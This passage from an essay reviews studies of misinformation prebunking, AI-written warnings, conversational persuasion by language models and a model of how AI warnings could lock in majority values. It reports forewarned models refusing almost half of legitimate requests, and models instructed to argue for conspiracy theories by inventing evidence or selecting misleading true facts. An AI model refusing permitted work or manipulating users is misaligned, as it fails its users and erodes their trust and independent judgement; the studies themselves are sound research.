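Guo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They worried that people who learned the list of persuasion strategies (the "playbook") would distrust all rhetoric, so they wrote a reminder that a strategy shows how somebody communicates a claim, not whether it is true. They tested the playbook with and without the reminder.

In the first tests, language models played 50 simulated American adults and rated how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The 280 claims, 40 true and 240 false, concerned events after the training of GPT-4o-mini, the main model used, had ended, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The table shows how much higher the models rated true claims than false ones. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash cover only the false claims for which it reported having no factual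 basis to judge.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Playbook only | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| Playbook and reminder | 2.06 | 1.96 |

Without the reminder, the playbook made Gemini worse at the task. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, Gemini rated true claims higher than before and false ones lower. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder, so the risk depends on which model receives the warning.

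In July 2026, Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 749 American adults. Those who received the playbook read about the 13 groups of strategies and practised on three claims with feedback. Everyone then rated 20 claims. Compared with no briefing, the playbook and reminder together widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance (p = .39). The gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about topics that participants called unfamiliar, but hardly changed for familiar topics. Participants reported their familiarity only after the briefing, so the briefing may have influenced their answers.

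Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09, so a technique-based warning need not make people cynical, even when it teaches persuasion in detail. But people who received the playbook without the reminder did not become measurably more cynical either, so the only evidence that the reminder prevents harm comes from Gemini.

The materials also made the task easier than judging a real campaign. Guo and colleagues took the true claims from news outlets and official sources. These claims include the length of the boat parade at the Olympics and the loose wire that contributed to power failures on the ship that hit the bridge. Sentences like these give readers little rhetoric to distrust. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, 192 of them with some form of the playbook as guidance. The experiment thus tested whether people could tell plain facts from falsehoods that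 mostly followed the playbook, but not how they would treat a true message written to move them, like King's speech or Fox's pamphlet.

A separate test shows that propagandists could use the list too. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the strategies and the patterns in which they occur together, simulated readers found its false claims more believable, and the average rating rose from 2.68 to 2.94. Briefing the simulated readers with the playbook and the reminder more than cancelled this gain. Because of the risk of misuse, the researchers share the full briefing only on request. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the practice examples favour one side.

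### What a technique warning needs to add

The reminder takes only a sentence or two, and every technique-based warning could include it. Its exact wording may matter. The version for people was an instruction to treat strategies as "one signal among others". The longer version for language models included a reminder that true claims also cite real experts and describe events that stir strong emotions, and a question about whether the claim was accurate to the best of the model's knowledge. That question may account for some of the reminder's effect. Pulitzer Center describes an experiment by Pennycook's group in which a video about emotional manipulation helped people spot the technique but not tell real headlines from fake ones. When the researchers combined such videos with a prompt to think about accuracy, people got better at telling real headlines from fake ones.

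A neutral warning would also show honest uses of the technique and dishonest messages that avoid it. Such a warning about emotional language might read:

> Some people use fear or pity to make you accept a claim without evidence, but others write with feeling because they are describing something terrible. You can test the claim by putting it in plain words and asking what evidence there is for it. The same test helps when the writing is calm, because bland words can hide something terrible.

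The examples that go with this text could come from several political sides or from none, and researchers would then have to test whether the warning treats the sides alike. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between Republican and Democratic participants in how much the briefing helped (p = .58), but a warning can help both groups equally and still lower trust in one party's messages more than the other's. To check for this, researchers would need true and false messages from both sides, with equally strong evidence and emotion.

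For moral appeals, even the improved warning is incomplete, because it deals only with whether a claim is true. Fox's readers could have restated the pamphlet in plain words and looked up how many people died on slave ships and plantations, but they would still have had to decide whether those deaths were a reason to stop buying sugar. Setting pity aside as a manipulation technique would have made that harder to decide well, since pity was part of understanding what the numbers meant. So people who warn about emotional language should add that a strong feeling may be the right response to the facts.

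## What happens when an AI writes or gives the warning?

Each new rumour needs its own refutation, and rumours usually spread faster than experts can write. Teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques avoids this work, but it can make them distrust an honest pamphlet as easily as a dishonest one. Alternatively, a language model can write a prebunk against a specific claim within minutes after it appears.

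### Prebunks written from a template

In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested such prebunks on 4,293 registered voters in August 2024, three months before the American presidential election. They chose five rumours: that voter fraud had changed election results, that the voter rolls were full of ineligible people, that hackers had altered votes, that changes in the count after election night were suspicious, and that certain voting machines and methods were used to commit fraud.

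For each rumour, the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) received a supporting article from the right-wing website Breitbart. It also received official answers to election rumours from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government. Its fixed instructions were to write a forewarning, a weak version of the rumour in two or three sentences, and a refutation.

The prebunk on voter rolls, for instance, begins with a warning that politically motivated actors often spread false information about elections. It then describes an imaginary report that more than 10,000 voters in one state are at least 150 years old. It answers the report by explaining that many registration systems enter a placeholder, such as 1 January 1900, when someone's date of birth is unknown.

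About half the participants read the prebunk on their assigned rumour, and the others read an AI-written article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read the Breitbart article. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 10 before and after the reading. The last two columns give the prebunk's effect, adjusted for starting scores and personal background.

| | Without a prebunk | With a prebunk | Effect at once | Effect after a week |
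|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour | 4.89 to 5.32 | 4.85 to 4.78 | −0.55 | −0.17 |
| Confidence in the national count | 6.62 to 6.25 | 6.69 to 6.52 | +0.19 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The Breitbart articles increased people's belief in the rumours, and the prebunks prevented this (d = −0.23). Linegar and colleagues found no clear difference between the parties and no sign that the prebunks backfired. The protection was clearest for the rumour about voter rolls, where belief rose by 1.01 points without a prebunk and by 0.05 with one.

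A week later, more than two thirds of the prebunk's effect on belief had gone. But the Breitbart articles had lost their influence too. Among the unwarned people who answered again, belief averaged 4.87, compared with 4.82 before they read anything, so the articles had little remaining effect for a prebunk to prevent.

The gain in confidence had disappeared. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* says it was still measurable, but the preprint's figures contradict this. Royal Society Open Science published the study in 2026. The published abstract, included in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, mentions a lasting effect only on belief in the rumours.

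### Did human review help?

Linegar and colleagues found that human review of the articles made no measurable difference to how much they reduced belief in the rumours. Experts repeatedly edited the instructions until the model produced an article on voter fraud that satisfied them. The model then used the same instructions to write about the other four rumours, and nobody revised those articles. The comparison is therefore between articles on different rumours. The unreviewed articles reduced belief by 0.10 points more than the reviewed one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 points less to 0.38 points more, so review could still have made a noticeable difference. All five articles also depended on the experts' work on the instructions.

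The reviewers also missed a mistake in the article on voter fraud. It says that a recount in Maricopa County, Arizona, gave Joe Biden 99 more votes and Donald Trump 261 fewer, and that these changes amount to 0.0017% of the total. With 2.1 million ballots, the right figure is about 0.017%, ten times as high. That is still tiny, so the article's argument holds. But the trial measured whether the articles persuaded people, and an article with a serious error might have persuaded them just as well.

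More troubling, the prebunk on hacking refutes a much weaker case than the one people went on to read. It describes an imaginary whistleblower who watched foreign hackers change thousands of votes with a click. The Breitbart article cited news reports that some machines record votes in barcodes that voters can't read, and it quoted a federal judge who had written that the risks were "neither hypothetical nor remote". A reader can take the judge's concern seriously and still correctly believe that nobody hacked the election. Yet the prebunk advises readers to be wary of alarming claims of "vulnerabilities" in general. Linegar and colleagues did not report whether the prebunk made readers take the judge's concern less seriously.

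### Any text can serve as the trusted source

The template doesn't require the model to check its source. Before the model has seen any evidence about a particular election, the instructions direct it to emphasise how rare fraud is and how many safeguards exist. That is a fair summary for the United States, but officials in a country where the government stuffs ballot boxes could supply their own answers and request prebunks in the same format. A model might object, but the template doesn't instruct it to.

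The article about remote work sounds as authoritative as the ones based on CISA's answers, even though it had no comparable source. Linegar and colleagues gave the model one of the election prebunks and asked for something similar on city planning. The model wrote a warning against headlines claiming that 70% of city-centre offices stand empty. It corrected them with a study by a "Dr. Michael Lofton", but didn't say where the study had appeared.

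Even a good official source may not last. CISA's page has since gone offline, and Linegar and colleagues now link to an archived copy. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that the team has released a public tool that drafts prebunks from trusted facts. Linegar told Caltech that they are also working with state officials on chatbots that would give voters information based on their own state's laws and procedures. A state is a good source on where and when to vote, but it has an interest in the answer when a voter asks whether it ran the last election properly.

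### An AI presenter

People may trust an AI less than a person and still learn as much from its warning. *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, from the extremism lab PERIL, reports two randomised studies from 2026. In the first, 2,394 American adults watched either a short video about techniques of Holocaust distortion or no video. The videos had either a human presenter or an AI avatar labelled as such. Viewers liked and trusted the avatar noticeably less, but they learned to recognise the techniques equally well. PERIL concludes that the benefit comes from the content, not the messenger.

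Right after the videos, 72% of viewers recognised the technique in an unrelated post, compared with 43% of people who had watched nothing. Four and a half weeks later, the figures were 75% and 63%. The gap narrowed because the control group improved, perhaps through practice with the test. The effect of a 20-second version with the AI presenter was less durable than that of the 45-second videos.

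PERIL's second study tested videos on three other antisemitic narratives, and one video backfired. It explained that holding all Jews responsible for the Israeli government's actions is a form of collective blame. Afterwards, 87% of viewers recognised collective blame in an unrelated post, compared with 66% of the control group. But viewers also found the antisemitic claim slightly more credible, and this happened again when PERIL retested the video and tried a slightly different script. Measuring only recognition would have made the video look successful. AI makes it easy to produce hundreds of such videos, but finding the harmful ones still requires trials with real people.

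### Conversations that answer a person's own reasons

An AI in a conversation can ask people what they find convincing, which the writer of a prebunk has to guess. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by d = 0.79 and d = 1.15 in two sets of results. These effects are far larger than those of most prebunks, but the task was different because the model was arguing against something people already believed, just after they had told it why they believed it.

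*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what made the conversations work by removing their features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, averaging about 80, and rated it again after the model replied.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
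|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Ordinary conversation | 14.6 |
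| One message tailored to the participant | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI persuades people mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and that a human with the same evidence might be just as persuasive. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so being friendly or seeming neutral may still help somewhat.

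The second row of the table matters most for inoculation because it tests the simplest kind of forewarning. Those participants were told only that an AI was about to try to persuade them, and this did not measurably protect them. In the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust but also did not reliably reduce the influence of the article they read next. A label or disclaimer is therefore unlikely to give users much protection from an AI's arguments.

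The single message kept about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for prebunking because a message is easier to deliver than a conversation. Trust in AI helped but was not essential. Across three experiments, belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control groups among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

In the second experiment, the conversations also reduced belief among people who said that most of those close to them shared it, by 7.3 points more than in the control group. This does not necessarily contradict Nguyen's view that evidence achieves little in an echo chamber, because people whose friends share a belief may not have learned to distrust everyone else. These participants had also volunteered for an online study and were willing to discuss their theory with an AI.

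*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories that are still developing. A conversation at that stage is closer to a prebunk because many people haven't made up their minds yet.

### The same models can argue for the conspiracy

If facts are what persuade people, claims that only sound factual may persuade them too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

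| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o as released | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate information | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The last three models, like GPT-5.2, had explicit permission to invent evidence. But GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points. It's good news that a developer can build a model that behaves this way, but the other three models show that users can't count on it.

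In the first experiment, participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories about as unbiased as the one that argued against them, and they thought its arguments were slightly better. So a user's impression that an AI is fair is poor evidence that its warning is honest.

Telling GPT-4o to stick to accurate information made it about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories. In some conversations, it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But belief still rose on average, because a model can select true statements and leave out their context so that they suggest something false. A prebunk can mislead in the same way. The invented cigarette advertisement described earlier was right about correlation but left out the heaviest smokers. Checking each sentence of an AI's warning would catch invented statistics but could miss a one-sided selection of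 facts.

Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level, after a second conversation told people that the AI had misled them and rebutted its false claims. The correction came straight away, so this result doesn't show what happens to someone who lives with the false belief for months and never receives a correction.

Conversations against a theory also changed what people were willing to post far more than conversations in favour of it did. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After conversations against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by about 22. Conversations in favour raised the share of supportive posts by at most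 9 points, even with models that had changed people's beliefs considerably. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing a claim that might be false.

Costello and colleagues also cite experiments on topics other than conspiracy theories, in which conversations with language models changed people's support for presidential candidates and reduced scepticism about climate change and vaccines. In these experiments too, the models seem to have persuaded people mainly by supplying a large amount of relevant information. When a question has a settled answer, an outsider can check whether the AI is moving people towards it, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a change in support for a candidate is an improvement.

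### Warnings given to language models

An assistant that warns people also has to judge claims itself, and researchers have begun to inoculate models for that purpose. *Beyond Belief*, discussed earlier for its results on credibility ratings, also tested what five models did with false information. Each model read 196 false notices, such as payment requests and schedule changes, and 196 legitimate ones. After the model rated a notice's credibility, a user asked it to do what the notice said, using simulated tools.

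The models acted on many of the notices they had just rated as untrustworthy, from 27% in one model to 99% in another. The next table shows how often the models carried out false and legitimate requests, with and without a simple forewarning.

| Model | False requests, no warning | False requests, forewarning | Legitimate requests, no warning | Legitimate requests, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
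| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

After the forewarning, Gemini nearly stopped acting on false notices, but it also stopped doing almost half of the legitimate work it had done before. The measure of discernment used for headlines, d′, can also show how well a model distinguishes legitimate requests from false ones. It fell from about 1.78 to 1.43 for Gemini and from 1.08 to 0.70 for Llama. Both models became more reluctant to act and worse at choosing when to do so, even though the forewarning had made their credibility ratings more accurate.

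Two fuller prebunks, which added examples and refutations, did no better than the forewarning on any of the models. In people, by contrast, Maertens and colleagues found that boosters explaining the technique again helped more than boosters repeating the warning. Perhaps the models already had information about how scams work and needed only a prompt to use it. Asking the models to rate a notice first also reduced the share of false requests they carried out, by an average of 15 percentage points.

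Training worked better than warnings but had its own drawbacks. The researchers trained Llama and the smaller Gemma to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. When the models rated each message first, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama and from 87% to 16% for Gemma. But Gemma also carried out fewer legitimate requests (84%, down from 98%), and the training protected both models much less when they weren't asked for a rating.

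The briefing on persuasion strategies in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* helped GPT-4o-mini far more than it helped people, so tests on simulated readers are a poor substitute for trials with real ones.

*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) describes a different kind of inoculation, for helping models detect disinformation. It consists of a warning that a text may hide malicious intent, followed by an AI-written analysis of what that intent might be. This is closer to source discrediting than to McGuire's method. It focuses the model on why somebody wrote a text, which may be a useful clue but does not settle whether the text is true.

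A developer who warns a model about a kind of message also influences everyone who asks the model about such messages. If the warning leads the model to label well-founded reports as suspicious, users will take that label as the model's own assessment, without seeing the warning.

### How an assistant's warnings differ

Doctors, teachers and parents have long warned people about bad arguments. An AI assistant has four features rarely found together in one human adviser.

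An AI can fit a warning to one person. A leaflet about vaccines has to deal with the most common worry, but an assistant can answer the one a user has just described. Costello and colleagues point out that no human knows the evidence on every theory people might bring up. But the assistant could also choose the arguments most likely to persuade that person, whether or not they are good ones. *Just the Facts* did not test a general message that ignored the participant's own reasons, so it is unclear how much the tailoring added.

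An AI can repeat a warning whenever the subject comes up. The booster experiments used at most one reminder, while somebody who consults an assistant every day could receive dozens, each in new words, and might not notice the repetition. In PERIL's first study, 57% of viewers could not recall the video after four and a half weeks, but they still recognised the technique more often than people who had never seen one. If warnings against sources last in the same way, a user may go on distrusting a newspaper after forgetting the warning that caused the distrust, which would make it hard to reconsider.

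An AI assistant gives its warning in private. Rush Limbaugh broadcast his attacks on journalists, so Jamieson and Cappella could count them and the journalists could reply. If an assistant tells a user that an economist's arguments are misleading, the economist will probably never find out. Researchers can ask the assistant similar questions, but its answers may depend on what the user has told it before.

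An AI can also give millions of people the same framing. Suppose 1,000 doctors each advise 1,000 patients, and one doctor in ten wrongly tells patients to ignore a sound new study. Then 100,000 patients get bad advice, but they may discover the mistake by comparing notes with the other 900,000 or seeing a second doctor. Now suppose all million patients ask one assistant, which has a one in ten chance of making the same mistake. The expected number of misled patients is still 100,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. If it is a million, none of them can find another patient who was told something different.

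In reality, people use several assistants, and the same assistant may give different answers. A developer who discovers the mistake can also correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with 100 doctors. The danger is greatest when competing assistants were trained on much the same material and make the same mistake, because then asking a second one doesn't help.

### Warnings people ask for and warnings they don't

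Someone who pastes an email into a chat and asks whether it is a scam has chosen the topic and knows that the reply is a warning. When the assistant gives a warning unasked, it or its developer has chosen the topic, and the user may take the warning for a neutral part of the answer. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* describes prebunks that pop up unprompted and others that appear when people search for terms related to disputed issues, such as vaccines or global warming. The search-triggered prebunks are an intermediate case, because people who search for "vaccines" have asked about the subject but not for a warning, and somebody else has decided which searches will produce one.

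Volunteered warnings are sometimes the only useful kind, because the people who most need a warning often don't know to ask for one. A user who tells an assistant to pay a fraudster's invoice suspects nothing, but would want to be warned before the money is sent. That warning is about one payment, and the user can check it by phoning the company the invoice claims to be from. A volunteered warning about an argument is harder to check. If an assistant adds to an answer about taxes that the user will hear misleading claims from one school of economists, the user has to trust the assistant or learn some economics.

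A single answer can contain both kinds. If a voter asks one of the planned election chatbots when the count will finish, it might say that postal ballots take longer to count, so the totals may shift after election night. That answers the question and also prepares the voter for a common rumour. If the chatbot adds that politically motivated people will call the shift a fraud, it has volunteered a judgement about other people's motives. In an experiment by Carey and colleagues, prebunks worked at least as well without such a forewarning, which gives some reason to think that the second part would add nothing.

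People who ask for a warning may not have an open mind, either. They might ask an AI to inoculate them against someone they disagree with, as in "My sister will tell me at dinner that we should sell the house. What do I say to her?" The assistant could give a weak version of her case and a confident reply, which is what the user asked for and would probably enjoy reading. Or it could explain why a sensible person might want to sell, and say which of her reasons it can't answer. Only the second reply gives the sister a fair chance of changing the user's mind.

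## Could an AI's warnings protect a society's values from legitimate challenge?

When a user asks an assistant for arguments to use against a sister, the answer affects one family decision. If an assistant gives millions of people a similar warning about a moral argument, it could affect what a whole society continues to believe. Developers also train assistants partly on what people believe, so one assistant's warnings could help shape the beliefs used to train the next one.

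### How the loop works

Most people think that it is acceptable to eat meat, and a minority of critics attack this view. An assistant might end up protecting it as follows:

1. A developer trains the assistant on human writing and on people's ratings of its answers. Most of the writers and raters take it for granted that eating meat is acceptable, and the assistant learns to treat this as one of its users' values.
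2. A user asks whether free-range lamb is worth the extra money. The assistant answers, and adds that campaigners use shocking footage to manipulate people into giving up meat.
3. A month later the user comes across some slaughterhouse footage, remembers the warning and scrolls on.
4. Because many users do the same, fewer people change their minds. The next survey finds that a large majority still approves of eating meat, and so do most of the people who write and rate the next round of training data.
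5. The developer concludes that the assistant had understood its users' values correctly, and trains its successor on the new data.

This can happen without anyone lying or planning it. The campaigners may well have picked the footage because it is shocking, and the developer may sincerely want to serve its users. The developer's mistake is to treat the survey as independent evidence of what people value, although the assistant helped to produce the result. The loop works the same way whether the critics of meat are right or wrong.

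A mistaken warning is easier to correct when it concerns facts rather than values. If an assistant wrongly told people to ignore a report of ineligible voters, an auditor could still use the electoral rolls to show that the report was true. Part of the dispute over meat is also factual, and an inspector could find out whether the footage was typical. But no record shows how much an animal's suffering should count against the pleasure of a meal. That question may still have a right answer, but the closest thing to a check is to let people hear the best arguments on each side and see what they conclude, and the warnings distort that process.

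### A small model of the loop

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the warnings would have to be. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not forecast anything. Let s be the share of people who hold what is now the majority view. Each year a share r of the dissenters adopt the view, and a share c of its supporters would give it up because of the challenge. Warnings block a fraction b of that persuasion, so next year's support is

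s + r(1 − s) − c(1 − b)s

Support stops changing when as many people join as leave, which happens at

s = r / (r + c(1 − b))

Suppose that r is 0.02, c is 0.05 and support starts at 90%.

| Persuasion blocked (b) | Support after 20 years | Long-run support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 80% |

Without warnings, the view loses its majority in the fifteenth year. It keeps its majority permanently only if b is above 1 − r/c, which is 0.6 here. Increases in b have more effect when b is already high. Raising b from 0 to 0.6 adds 21 percentage points to long-run support, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 adds another 30. An assistant could also increase support by persuading dissenters. Doubling r to 0.04 without any warnings gives long-run support of 44%, the same as blocking half of the persuasion.

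So far b is fixed, which leaves out the loop between public opinion and the assistant's warnings. Suppose instead that developers look at surveys, and their assistants give strong warnings (b = 0.9) only while a majority supports the view. Support then climbs to 80% in a society that starts at 60%, and sinks to 29% in one that starts at 40%. Both societies hear the same arguments, but they end up with opposite majorities because of what people happened to think when the assistant arrived.

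### What would raise or lower b?

Current trials suggest that b is fairly low. In the Dutch replication of McGuire's experiment, inoculation prevented a little over a third of the loss of belief. If half of a view's supporters heard a warning that blocked a third of the persuasion, b would be about 0.17 and long-run support would be 32%, hardly more than without a warning. If all of them heard it and it never wore off, support would be about 38%. These estimates are rough because the trial measured people's ratings of a belief, not how many people abandoned it. Warnings also wear off, many within weeks, which lowers b further.

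Repeating the warnings could push b up again. A more serious possibility is that people come to hear most arguments through an assistant, for instance because it summarises the news. The assistant could then attach the warning to the argument itself, so coverage would be almost complete and the warning would have no time to fade. The same assistant would also determine how well the argument was summarised.

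Rival assistants should lower b if they disagree, though assistants trained on much the same material may not. Suppose that half the population uses an assistant that blocks 90% of the persuasion and half uses one that gives no warnings. If everyone switches between the two, b is 0.45 and long-run support is 42%. If people stick to one assistant and the two groups never mix, the population divides into two camps, with support at 80% in the group that gets warnings and 29% in the other, or 54% overall.

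People also learn from friends, films and their own experience. A warning about campaigners' footage will have little effect on someone who takes a summer job in a slaughterhouse. The model also leaves out children, who grow up without having heard the old warnings, though they may well hear new ones.

### Research on feedback between AI and its users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a more general version of this loop, without advance warnings. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas or values becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives fade away. They give geocentrism as an example of a false belief that a population might lock in. Their other examples are slavery and racism, where they think the danger is better described as harmful values than as false beliefs.

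In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate a quantity. Each person keeps taking slightly inaccurate measurements and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to all of them. Each person treats the report as fresh evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then incorporates their increased confidence into its next report.

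What happens next depends on trust. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, and 1 means trusting it as much as oneself. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong value. With 100 people and one AI, this happens as soon as both weights are slightly above 0.1. Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the accidents of the first few measurements are never corrected.

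The proof shows only that the group will not settle on exactly the right value, so it could still end up close. The people in the main example also never talk to one another and never notice the double counting. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large N does not guarantee lock-in. They also say that fact-checking works against lock-in, as does knowledge an AI gains independently of humans.

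Next, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court. In each round, the model also played an authority that summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people revised their views. On the Ginsburg question, they started in two clusters, and after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinion gathered near one end of the scale. It's hard to know how much of this to expect from humans, because one model played every part and the simulated people got no new evidence about the world between rounds.

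The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. If models reinforce people's ideas, variety should fall over time, and faster after the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data.

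Over time, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The results were clearer at the version switches, where the trend on the main measure turned downwards in all three cases with data. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of a switch suggests that the switch contributed. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed downwards after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = .07).

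Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Their measure records which subjects people write about, not which side they take, and a person could ask about fewer moral questions while becoming more open-minded about each. So the study gives a reason to look for lock-in but doesn't show that any belief has become harder to change. They propose randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. The extension could add warnings for some users and not others, which would test the loop described here more directly.

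Other researchers have tested single steps in the laboratory. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, an AI suggested text favouring one side while people wrote about whether social media is good for society. The views they reported afterwards leaned the same way. Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained an AI on slightly biased human judgements, such as whether faces looked sad or happy. The AI exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with it became more biased themselves. This experiment covered the full loop from people to AI and back, but judging faces is very different from making moral judgements.

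### The warning about outside agitators

In September 1957, Martin Luther King spoke at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which trained union and civil rights organisers. The Georgia Commission on Education, a state agency that campaigned for segregation, sent a photographer and published a picture of King there in a broadsheet that called Highlander a communist training school. Segregationists later put the picture on billboards across the South. The school was not communist, but one man in the photograph did write for a communist newspaper, so anyone who checked the caption would have found something true in it.

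White southerners who believed the broadsheet had a reason to dismiss King long before he led demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963. They felt no need to hear his objections to segregation because they already believed that such people came from outside to stir up trouble. More moderate people used a milder version of this argument. That April, eight white clergymen published a statement calling the Birmingham demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and objecting that outsiders were partly leading them. A few months earlier, they had urged Alabamians to obey court orders to desegregate. King answered from jail that a local civil rights organisation had invited him, and that Black Americans had nearly always found "wait" to mean "never".

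In 1966, Gallup found that 63% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of King. In 2011, 94% had a favourable one. An assistant trained to reflect American opinion in 1966 would have had plenty of data suggesting that its users saw King as a troublemaker. It could have warned them about him in good faith, and the next poll would have looked like evidence that the warning was right.

The warnings eventually failed. Newspapers and television showed police in Birmingham turning dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, many of them children, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964. Black southerners also had their own churches and newspapers, which did not repeat the segregationists' warnings. In the small model, b never came close to 1 for the country as a whole. The warnings may have delayed the change, but nobody can say by how much. The case is a weak precedent for permanent lock-in,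 which was prevented because people could see the pictures without anyone explaining them first.

### The case for defending a consensus

Some widely shared values deserve to be defended, and people do use deception to attack them. According to a US indictment, a Russian company ran an Instagram account called Woke Blacks before the 2016 presidential election, which told Black Americans that they would be better off not voting at all than choosing the lesser of two evils. A warning that outsiders were running such accounts would have been accurate and useful.

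Yet sincere activists also argued that neither candidate deserved a vote, and the Russian company's deception did not weaken their argument. A warning that foreigners were posing as Black activists would have dealt with the deception, but a broader warning that anyone who questions voting is a manipulator would also have dismissed the sincere activists.

An assistant that gives no warnings doesn't ensure that the better argument wins either. In the small model, long-run support without warnings is 29% whether supporters leave because of good arguments or lies. The next table therefore divides the 5% into manipulation and sound argument, and compares warnings that block 90% of both with warnings that block 90% of the manipulation only.

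| What persuades 5% of supporters each year | No warnings | All persuasion blocked by 90% | Only manipulation blocked by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation 4%, sound argument 1% | 29% | 80% | 59% |
| Manipulation 1%, sound argument 4% | 29% | 80% | 33% |

The last column shows the result a defender of the consensus should want. Support for the consensus holds up fairly well if its critics are mostly manipulators, and falls if they mostly have a point. With indiscriminate warnings, support ends at 80% in both cases, so a developer who saw that figure in a survey could not tell whether the assistant had protected a good value from lies or a bad one from criticism.

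### What developers' rules allow

Whether a real assistant would behave like the one in the meat example depends partly on its developer's rules. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. One of the defaults was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". That default would have done little to prevent the loop, because such a warning is meant to keep people from changing their minds. In February 2025, OpenAI added a commitment to intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions, which addresses the problem more directly.

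OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. This makes it more important whose values a model has learned, and when. The Spec's five main values now include human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

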